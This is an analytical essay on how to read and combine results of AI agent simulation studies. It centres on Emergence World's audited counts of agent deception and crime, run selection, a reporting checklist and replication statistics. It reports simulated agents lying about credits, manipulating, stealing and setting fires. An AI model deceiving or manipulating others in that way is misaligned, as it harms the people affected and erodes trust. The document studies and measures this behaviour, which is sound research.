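The blog post's zero crimes and the paper's 18 deceptions measure different things, so they do not conflict. But if a crime is any broken rule, as Gizmodo guessed, the Claude world had zero crimes only if its rules allowed lying. The paper is inconsistent about whether they did. Its description of the experiment lists deception among the explicit prohibitions, as the blog post does, but its definition of the deception measure says that deceptive acts break no explicit rule. The prompts and constitution in the appendix support the definition, since they ban violence, theft and arson but not lying.

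Akkil and colleagues checked the language model's deception flags in every world against the simulation's records.

| World | Flagged | Confirmed | Set aside | Rejected | Could not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 39 | 11 | 14 | 17 |

The 11 cases set aside were false claims that Claude agents spread as part of experiments they had announced within the simulation. The GPT-5-mini world had no flags.

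Akkil and colleagues confirmed fewer than half of the model's flags, even though it made few mistakes across the 70,489 actions it screened. If all 31 rejected and uncheckable flags were false alarms, it wrongly flagged about 0.04% of honest actions. Confirmed deception was so rare that even this error rate would produce about as many false flags as true ones. Someone who relied on the unchecked flags would have found the Claude and mixed worlds almost equally deceptive.

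The Claude world's lead in confirmed deception may not mean that it had the most deception. If all nine uncheckable flags in the mixed world were real, that world would have 21 cases to the Claude world's 18. Payment records can expose a lie about credits but not a vague attempt at manipulation, so agents that lie about credits are easier to catch. The Claude world's lead over the Grok world is also small when measured per day. The Claude world had 1.2 confirmed cases per day over 15 days, while the Grok world had about one per day before its agents died.

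Akkil and colleagues recommend comparing rates per action because one false plea can count several times. These rates adjust for how many actions the agents took, but they can still count the same plea more than once. Comparing the number of separate episodes would avoid this, but Akkil and colleagues estimate that number only for the Claude world.

All four deception flags against Claude agents in the mixed world were false alarms, caused by genuine offers of credits for votes, so it is also untrue that Claude agents deceived others in every world. Akkil and colleagues attribute 10 of the mixed world's 12 confirmed deceptions to Gemini agents and report that all three flags against Grok agents held up. Those add up to 13 deceptions, not 12, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

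The audit therefore does not show that Claude is the most deceptive of the four models.

### One run or several

Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who rebuilt the town with Grok agents, write that Emergence AI ran one world per model, five runs in total. But Emergence AI says in both the blog post and the paper that it ran each configuration several times and presents one of those runs.

Only Emergence AI knows how many runs it did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues worked from the released material, which covers five runs. Their statement accurately describes the public data, but it is not evidence about any runs that Emergence AI kept private. The GitHub page may have added to the confusion, since it describes five worlds that ran for 15 days each and does not mention repeats.

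The original authors are the better source on whether they repeated their runs. Their statement still deserves less weight than a published result, because outsiders cannot check it and claiming repeat runs makes their findings look more solid. Logs from even one more run would confirm that repeats exist.

In other respects, Hyland-Wood and colleagues document their work more carefully than Emergence AI does. They registered their hypotheses before the main runs, reported every run, and recorded the date and reason for each later change. They also disclose that they helped design the technology they tested. These practices make their own results easier to trust, but they don't make a sentence about someone else's study more reliable.

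### Eight things to look for

The disagreements over Emergence World suggest eight tests for any write-up of an agent study. Each test catches one kind of error, but a write-up that passes it can still mislead.

| What to look for | Error it catches | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A stated number of runs | Treating one accident as typical | The number may leave out crashed or discarded runs |
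| A reason for the choice of run | Showing only the most dramatic run | A run can be typical on one measure and extreme on another |
| A definition of each outcome | Comparing counts of different things | The counting program may not follow the definition |
| Public logs | Miscounts and examples out of context | The logs may cover only the runs that the authors chose to show |
| A separate check on automated labels | False alarms | The check may miss whatever the classifier missed |
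| Numbers that readers can trace to data | Copying and arithmetic errors | The data may contain errors of their own |
| Headlines that fit the limitations | Claims that go beyond the evidence | A general disclaimer can accompany almost any claim |
| Dated changes | Using an old figure as if it were current | The newer figure may be worse |

Calling a run "representative" means little without a rule for choosing it. Crime in the rebuilt town varied so much under identical rules that even the middle run would not have shown the range. Authors can avoid choosing a run by its results if they commit in advance to publishing the first one.

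Checks on automated labels are easy to overrate. Akkil and colleagues confirmed that their classifier had flagged every use of the tools for punching, stealing and arson. As they point out, this does not show how precise its deception flags are, because no particular tool call indicates a lie. They also audited the deception flags and found false alarms, but the audit could not detect lies that the classifier had missed. The classifier read at most 300 characters of each action's details, and a technical failure made it treat up to 200 actions in the Claude world as innocent without reading them.

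Reading a random sample of unflagged actions could still miss many lies. If someone read 300 and found none, the 95% upper bound on the share of lies would be 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%, which is about 700 of 70,000 actions. It would be more efficient to find every message in which an agent states its balance and compare each one with the payment records.

A reader can test a headline by adding its main limitation. Angelo's headline in Fortune calls Claude the safest. With the limitation added, it becomes "Ten Claude agents committed no crimes in one published run", which is accurate but much less striking. The difference between the two is roughly how far the original goes beyond the evidence. The article also describes the five simulations as each using a different model, but the fifth used all four models together.

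### The ODD+LLM checklist

Downes and colleagues, who rebuilt the naming game, propose a more formal standard called ODD+LLM. It extends ODD, a template researchers have used since 2006 to describe simulations of interacting agents. Authors using ODD describe each agent's behaviour with equations or rules. The behaviour of a language-model agent also depends on how the software assembles each prompt and interprets each reply, so ODD+LLM adds five blocks of questions.

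Downes and colleagues applied the checklist to 28 simulations published between 2023 and 2026. They scored each item 2 if a reader could determine the answer from the paper and its linked materials, 1 if the answer was incomplete and 0 if the reader would have to guess.

| Block | What the authors should report | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Memory, tools, possible actions, communication between agents | 9 | 1.63 |
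| Identity | Where personas come from and their exact wording and layout | 6 | 1.57 |
| Model settings, whole system | Sources of nondeterminism, order of model calls | 2 | 0.90 |
| Model settings, each model | Exact version, provider, sampling settings | 6 | 0.48 |
| Behaviour, whole system | Who acts when, what carries over between steps | 2 | 1.73 |
| Behaviour, each type of model call | Prompt text, history, reading of replies, retries | 15 | 0.90 |
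| Validation | Number of runs, variation, controls, comparison with humans | 10 | 1.46 |

None of the 28 papers fully specified its main model call. In 37%, a reader could not determine the number of runs. Some 85% did not state a policy for retrying failed calls, and 93% did not report how often the software failed to read a model's reply. Someone rebuilding a simulation would have to make an average of 25 choices that the paper left open.

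Papers that drew policy conclusions described their main model call less completely than papers that explained a mechanism, averaging 0.72 compared with 1.00. The groups contain only 9 and 11 papers, and the policy simulations tended to be more complex, so the lower average may not reflect less care.

The GPT-5-mini agents in Emergence World died because they did not take the actions they needed to survive. According to the paper, the software retried up to three times when a model's service returned an error, but the paper does not report how often all the attempts failed. Nothing in it suggests that failed calls caused the deaths, but a reader cannot rule this out.

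One person scored all the papers against ODD+LLM, and Downes and colleagues have not yet tested whether the checklist helps people rebuild a study. It measures how fully authors describe their work, not whether the description is correct. Its new blocks do not cover how authors count outcomes or choose which run to present, so Emergence AI could have completed every item and still published both 352 and 237.

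### Why the later document is not always better

Later documents can correct earlier ones, but a different number is not necessarily a correction. In the blog post, the Claude world has the highest participation in votes, and between 55% and 85% of votes are in favour in both the mixed and Grok worlds. In the paper, the mixed world has the highest participation, with approval close to 55%, and the Grok world has high approval. Nothing in the paper marks these differences as corrections.

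Part of the gap could come from whether each document counts the proposer's vote, which the town's rules automatically record as in favour. If the other agents split four to four, approval is 50% without the proposer and 56% with it. Readers could use the released voting records, but not the publication dates, to check whether either document is right.

Emergence AI has since run a second experiment. 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg, describes seven worlds that ran for 16 days with staged shocks such as phishing attacks. In one scenario, agents accepted a false claim without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. These results are an update from new runs under different conditions, so they cannot settle how many crimes occurred in the first mixed world.

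A cautious document can also be less useful than a bold one. Akkil and colleagues' statement that numbers varied between runs is hard to dispute, but readers can't calculate anything from it. The blog post's claim that Claude agents turned to intimidation and theft exaggerates how many agents were involved, but it is specific enough to check. It also describes Kade's actions more accurately than the paper's table does.

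A longer write-up gives readers more evidence but also more places to find mistakes, so finding an error in it does not show that its numbers are less reliable than those in a shorter one. If every number had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a post with 20 numbers would have a 33% chance of containing at least one error, and a paper with 300 numbers would almost certainly contain one.

An error in one result often affects others that rely on the same data or program. If the program that counted crimes by agent was faulty, the violation rates for each model are probably wrong too, because they come from the same counts. The deception audit relies mainly on payment records, so the same fault would not affect it. So a reader can doubt that Flora set only 28 fires and still accept the audit's count of 18 false claims about credits.

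## How to combine results that differ

When several teams have each collected their own data on the same agent, a reader can combine their results instead of picking one. But one team's runs can all be wrong in the same way, so the weight of a result should not depend only on its number of runs.

### Shared error and noise

Suppose that several teams measure the same agent's score. Each run's result has three parts:

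- result = true value + shared error of the team's setup + noise of that run

The true value here is the average score over all reasonable ways of setting up the test. The shared error is the same in all of a team's runs, while the noise differs in every run. The shared error can come from the team's analysis as well as its test setup.

Write T for the variance of the shared error across teams and S for the variance of the noise. The average of n runs by one team then has this variance:

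- variance of one team's average = T + S/n

If the shared error has a standard deviation of 4 points and the noise has one of 6, T is 16 and S is 36. A single run has a standard error of √52, or 7.2 points. Averaging twenty runs lowers it to 4.2, but more runs by the same team can't lower it below 4.

Analysis choices alone can produce large shared errors. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a project in which more than 450 researchers reanalysed the data behind 100 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one, although 74% reached the same conclusion. All the researchers used the original data, so chance differences in data collection cannot explain why their results differed.

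For the same reason, two results that agree are not always two pieces of evidence. Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026), in *The Quantification of Replicability*, point out that comparing two estimates cannot show whether they agree because the effect is real or because both contain the same error.

### A worked example

A team runs an agent once and publishes a score of 72. It then repeats the run 20 times and gets an average of 64. An outside team rebuilds the test, does three runs and gets an average of 58.

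The simplest way to combine these results is to count all 24 runs equally:

- (72 + 20 × 64 + 3 × 58) / 24 = 63.6

This gives the authors 21/24, or 87.5%, of the weight. It would be right if the runs had no shared error.

With T = 16 and S = 36, the authors' 21 runs have an average of 64.4 and a variance of 16 + 36/21 = 17.7. The outside team's average has a variance of 16 + 36/3 = 28. The most precise combination weights each team by one over its variance:

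- authors' weight = (1/17.7) / (1/17.7 + 1/28) = 0.61
- combined estimate = 0.61 × 64.4 + 0.39 × 58 = 61.9

Moving from equal pooling to the shared-error model changes the estimate by less than two points but nearly triples the standard error, from √(36/24), or 1.2 points, to 3.3. The 95% interval widens from 61–66 to 55–68.

Under this model, the authors' 21 runs are worth about as much as 2.9 single runs by different teams (52/17.7). If the three outside runs had come from three separate teams, those three runs would therefore get slightly more than half of the weight, and the estimate would be 61.2. Splitting a budget of 24 runs among more teams helps in the same way as spreading attempts over more tasks:

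| How 24 runs are divided | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 team, 24 runs | 4.2 points |
| 3 teams, 8 runs each | 2.6 points |
| 8 teams, 3 runs each | 1.9 points |
| 24 teams, 1 run each | 1.5 points |

These figures assume that the errors common to one team's runs are unrelated to those common to the other team's. An outside team that runs the released program on a similar machine inherits most of the original team's errors. If it inherits all of them, its three runs are three more repeats, and 63.6 is the right average, but with a standard error of 4.2 points rather than 1.2. Replications that share an author with the original study fall somewhere between an independent replication and a repeat, and in psychology and education they agree with the original more often than other replications do. A corrected result replaces the faulty one, so only the corrected result should enter the average.

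### If the first run was published because it was striking

The calculation so far treats the 72 as an ordinary run. But the team may have published it because it was high, and might have dropped the project after a 60.

Psychology shows strong signs of this kind of selection. *Examining reproducibility in psychology* (van Aert and van Assen, 2017) notes that about 95% of published studies report a significant result in the predicted direction. Estimates of the average study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, range from only 35% to 47%. At that power, fewer than half of the studies should have found a significant result, even if every hypothesis were true.

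An obvious remedy is to discard the first run. In the example, this lowers the estimate only from 61.9 to 61.7, because the first run was one of the original team's 21. If that team had never repeated its study, the estimate would fall much further, from 62.9 (the first run's 72 combined with the outside team's 58) to 58.

Discarding the first run does not remove all of the bias, however, because a team with a high first score is more likely to have a setup that produces high scores. Suppose that an agent's true value is 60, that many teams test it once, and that a team publishes only if it scores at least 70. About one team in 12 will publish, and the published scores will average 73.3. Noise accounts for S/(T + S), or 69%, of the 13.3-point excess, and the shared error accounts for the other 31%. If these teams repeat their runs, their new scores will average about 64. Four points of the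 excess remain because of the teams' prompts and scoring, although the nine-point drop may suggest that the luck has gone. Only runs by outside teams will average 60.

A reader can allow for this by choosing the true value that maximises:

- (probability of all the results) / (probability that a first run reaches the cutoff)

The division is necessary because readers see only the results of teams that passed the cutoff. In the example, the estimate falls from 61.9 to 59.0 with a cutoff of 70, and to 60.0 with a cutoff of 65. Nobody outside the team knows the cutoff or whether there was one, and readers can't tell from the data, because the first run was only 1.3 standard errors above the repeats, a gap that chance often produces. Across these cases, the estimate ranges from 59 to 62 depending on the team's reasons for publishing.

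Pooling an original study with its replication without correcting for bias in the original carries that bias into the combined estimate. Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2021) repeat this frequent criticism of pooling in *How best to quantify replication success?* In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) tested methods that correct for bias in the original study and found them close to unbiased. When applied to a large set of social science replications, these methods gave estimates much closer to the replication than to the original.

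### What a replication should be expected to find

It is worth checking whether two results conflict before averaging them, because a conflict suggests that chance alone doesn't explain the difference. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) found 50 ways to measure whether a replication agrees with the original, each of which answers a different question. Three are useful here.

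Leek, Patil and Peng (2015), in *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science*, ask which results a replication could reasonably produce, given the original. Their answer is a prediction interval. For two scores it is:

- original result ± 1.96 × √(variance of the original + variance of the replication)

A prediction interval is wider than a confidence interval around the original result because it accounts for the replication's error as well as the original's.

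For the agent, the variances to use depend on who does the replication. If the same team repeats its run, its shared error is in both results and cancels out of the difference. If an outside team does the replication, both teams' shared errors remain in the difference and add 2T to its variance.

| Prediction from the first score of 72 | Variance of the difference | 95% prediction interval | Actual result |
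|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' 20 repeats | 36 + 36/20 = 37.8 | 59.9 to 84.1 | 64 |
| Outside team's 3 runs, ignoring shared error | 36 + 36/3 = 48 | 58.4 to 85.6 | 58 |
| Outside team's 3 runs, with shared error | 48 + 2 × 16 = 80 | 54.5 to 89.5 | 58 |

The authors' repeats do not conflict with their first run. The outside team's 58 appears to conflict with that run only if the analyst ignores shared error, as the usual formulas do. For example, *Prediction Interval* (Spence and Stanley, 2016) derives intervals that account only for sampling error. Someone who applied such a formula to the first run and the outside team's three runs would conclude that the replication had failed, although differences between setups are enough to explain the gap.

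Passing this test is weak evidence of agreement, because the last interval is 35 points wide. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington et al., 2021) notes the irony that the less certain an original finding is, the harder it is for a replication to contradict it. A study with one noisy run is almost impossible to refute with this test.

The test also assumes that nobody selected the original result for its size. Leek and colleagues applied it to 92 pairs of psychology studies from a project in which, by the usual count, only 36% of the originals had replicated. Seventy replications fell inside the interval and two fell above it. Leek and colleagues counted all 72, or 78% of the pairs (their paper prints 77%), as consistent with the originals. The other 20 fell below the interval, where chance alone would put two or three. Selecting original results for their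 size would produce this imbalance, but Leek and colleagues mention only that some effects may not replicate or that the studies may have differed in important ways.

### Whether the original could have detected the effect

A replication can also fall short of significance just because it is small. Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015) gives a test for separating these inconclusive replications from informative failures. The analyst finds the effect size that the original study would have had only a 33% chance of detecting. If the replication can rule out an effect that large, it is an informative failure, because any remaining effect is too small for the original study to have detected reliably. Otherwise, the replication is inconclusive.

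Suppose guessing would score 50 on the agent's test, so the original claim was that the agent beats guessing by 22 points. A two-sided test at the 5% level has a 33% chance of detecting an effect of 1.52 standard errors, which for one run is 1.52 × 7.2, or about 11 points.

The outside team found an advantage of 8 points with a standard error of 5.3. By Simonsohn's standard this result is inconclusive, because its difference from 11 points is well within chance. The team would have needed an average below about 52.3 to rule out an 11-point advantage. Many readers would still call the result a failed replication because it is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.13).

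Simonsohn's rule for planning, according to a post on the blog Data Colada, is that a replication with 2.5 times the original sample has an 80% chance of an informative failure if there is no real effect. The rule works for independent observations, but runs by one team are not independent. In the example, three outside runs would have only a 67% chance of an informative failure, and it would take 11 outside runs to reach 80%.

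The problem is worse when the original is more precise. If all 21 of the authors' runs count as the original, the relevant effect shrinks to 6.4 points. A single outside team would then have only a 48% chance, even with unlimited runs, because the error its runs share never averages out. Five outside teams with three runs each would have about an 86% chance.

### The replication Bayes factor

Verhagen and Wagenmakers proposed a third test in 2014, the replication Bayes factor. It compares the predictions of an imaginary sceptic, who believes there is no effect, with those of an imaginary proponent, who believes the original result, including its uncertainty. The factor is the probability of the new data according to the proponent, divided by their probability according to the sceptic.

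Ly, Etz and colleagues (2018), in *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating*, show that it can be calculated from two ordinary Bayes factors, each of which compares an effect with no effect:

- replication Bayes factor = Bayes factor for both studies together / Bayes factor for the original

One example is a test of whether apes expect other individuals to act on false beliefs. In the first experiment, 20 of 30 apes looked first at the place where the other individual should mistakenly search. The Bayes factor was 1.15, so the data were almost equally likely with or without an effect. In the second experiment, 17 of 22 apes looked there first. Combining the experiments gives 37 of 52 apes and a Bayes factor of 18.96, about 16 times that of the first experiment alone. The second experiment therefore provided far more evidence than the first, although the shares were similar (67% and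 77%).

The test can also provide evidence that there is no effect. One study reported that golfers sank more putts with a supposedly lucky ball. That result had a Bayes factor of only 1.8, and the results of a larger replication were 5.7 times as likely if the ball had no effect as if it had one.

For the agent, the sceptic expects the outside team's average to be near 50, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. A proponent who has seen only the first run expects about 72, with a standard deviation of 8.9. The actual average, 58, is 1.8 times as likely under the sceptic's prediction as under this proponent's. If the proponent has seen all 21 of the authors' runs, 58 is instead 1.6 times as likely under the proponent's prediction as under the sceptic's. Both ratios are close to 1, so the outside team's three runs barely distinguish the two positions.

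The original 21 runs are still useful evidence, and put the agent 3.4 standard errors above guessing. Adding the outside team's result lowers the estimate but makes it more precise, which raises that figure to 3.6. Selection aside, a replication that many would call a failure has slightly strengthened the case that the agent beats guessing, while weakening the case that it scores 72.

Ly and colleagues warn that their shortcut assumes a close replication. If everyone in the second study is 150 milliseconds slower, pooling the raw data inflates the spread and can hide an effect that was present in both studies. Similarly, if a slower server lowers every agent's score in the second study, pooling inflates the spread and can hide a difference between two agents. Centring each study's data before pooling solves this. In rare cases, the Bayes factor can also indicate a successful replication when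 the second study found a strong result in the wrong direction, unless the analyst specifies the direction in advance.

### Base rates from the social sciences

Results from one pair of studies are often ambiguous, so it helps to know how often similar findings replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest recent count, covering 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to education. The replications found a significant effect in the original direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% when each paper counts once.

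The median effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Small samples do not explain most of this drop, because the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

The success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues compared 13, including the three tests above:

| What counts as a success | Share of papers |
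|---|---|
| Original and replication together are significant | 75% |
| Small telescopes | 69% |
| Replication lies in the prediction interval | 51% |
| Replication Bayes factor favours the effect | 50% |
| Replication is significant in the same direction | 49% |
| Original lies in the replication's confidence interval | 29% |

The first definition is lenient because every original result was already positive. The last ignores any error in the original result. "Half of findings replicate" is therefore a fair summary under only some of the definitions.

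A single average also hides differences in the strength of the evidence. In experimental economics, a finding with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has about a one-in-four chance of replicating, according to *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026). A reasonable starting estimate of the chance of replication is well below 50% for a result that barely reached significance and above 50% for one with a p-value well below 0.05.

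These rates are only a rough guide for AI agent studies. Tyner and colleagues included only positive claims based on a statistical test of human data, and explicitly excluded simulated data. Many agent studies report a score without a statistical test. Their noise also differs, since one run on 500 tasks can measure a score to within a point or two, while one run of a simulated society is a poor predictor of the next.

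The kind of replication matters even more, since a rerun keeps the original's errors and a rebuild may have to use a different model. A base rate for agents would need to count reruns and rebuilds separately, and either rate could be above or below 50%.

The shrinkage is the finding most likely to apply to agent evaluation, because regression to the mean occurs wherever people select noisy results for being high. The size of the drop depends on how noisy the results are and how strictly people select them, so a reader can't simply assume that an agent's reported improvement will shrink by 60% because the median correlation did.

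### T is rarely known

The most practical objection to the shared-error model is that hardly anyone knows T, and two teams are not enough to estimate it. In the example, the teams' averages differ by 6.4 points, and the expected square of the difference is 2T + S/21 + S/3. Setting this equal to 6.4² gives T = 13.5, or a standard deviation of 3.7. That is close to the assumed 4, but it rests on a single difference, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation includes zero and extends past 100 points, the length of the entire scale.

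The reply is to try several values and see what changes.

| Standard deviation of the shared error | Authors' weight | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 87.5% | 63.6 | 61 to 66 |
| 2 points | 74% | 62.7 | 59 to 67 |
| 4 points | 61% | 61.9 | 55 to 68 |
| 8 points | 54% | 61.4 | 50 to 73 |

The estimate never falls below 61.2, however large T is, because the authors' weight never drops below one half. Uncertainty about T therefore has little effect on the best guess in this example, but it greatly affects the interval. A reader cannot tell whether the agent really scores above 60 without some idea of how large T is.

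A team can get a rough estimate of T by changing the prompt layout, the machine or the software around the model, and measuring how much more the average score varies than noise alone would produce. This estimate will usually be too low, because the variants still share whatever the team did not think to change.

Alongi and colleagues treat the spread between studies, T, as unknown and give it a probability distribution. The result then averages over many possible values of T instead of depending on one. Placing most of the distribution near zero amounts to pooling all the data, while moving it towards very large values amounts to analysing each study separately. With two or three studies, the result will largely reflect the distribution the analyst chose at the start.

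### Results that measure different things

Another objection is that the teams may be measuring different quantities. If the outside team used a newer model, the gap between 64 and 58 could reflect a real difference between the models rather than an error, and an average of 61.9 would describe neither model. Similarly, the average of METR's two trials of coding tools would not describe the effect of any real tool.

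Sometimes nobody can tell in advance whether a study replicates earlier work or extends it to a new question. Alongi and colleagues give the example of a family of drugs that should all work by the same mechanism. A trial of a later variant is a replication if the variants are biologically equivalent and an extension if they are not. Alongi and colleagues treat the difference as one of degree, which depends on how much the true effects vary between studies.

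They also show why researchers should report the individual results alongside a combined estimate. In one invented pair of studies, the measured effects are 1.0 and −0.11, and in another they are 0.79 and 0.39. Their model gives both pairs almost the same average effect, 0.45, and almost the same probability that it exceeds a threshold of 0.1 (81% and 80%), but only the second pair gives much reason to expect the next study to agree.

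When the setups differ in legitimate ways, T measures real variety as well as error. The average is still useful for a question about such setups in general, but someone who plans to use the agent needs a prediction for one new setup. Its variance is the variance of the combined estimate plus T:

- 61.9 ± 1.96 × √(3.3² + 16) = 52 to 72

This range for the agent's long-run average when a new team runs it is considerably wider than the range of 55 to 68 for the true value. If there is reason to think the new setup resembles one of the two teams' setups, that team's result should count for more.

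### Whether weights hide judgement

To get a weight of 61%, someone had to choose T, decide which results to include and assume that each team's shared errors were unrelated to the other's. An analyst who dislikes the outside team's result could pick a small T and give the authors' result seven-eighths of the weight. The precise figure might then look objective and discourage readers from questioning the choice of T.

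This is a real risk, but leaving out the formula does not avoid it. Counting all runs equally assumes that T is zero, and quoting only the latest study assumes that the earlier ones are worthless. Informal verdicts can also follow an unstated rule. Tyner and colleagues let their replication teams or coordinators judge success as they saw fit, and the verdicts had a correlation of 0.98 with the significance test.

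Writing the assumptions down at least lets other people change them. An analyst can choose T and the list of studies before seeing the results, then publish each team's average and number of runs alongside the combined figure. A critic who thinks the shared error is 8 points instead of 4 can then quickly redo the calculation. With that change, the estimate falls by half a point and the interval nearly doubles in width.

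Sometimes such a calculation is inconclusive. López-Nicolás simulated the methods that Tyner and colleagues used, with typical sample sizes, and found that none could be used to determine reliably from one original study and one replication whether a finding had replicated. Runs by a new team will then usually do more to settle the question than a better formula.
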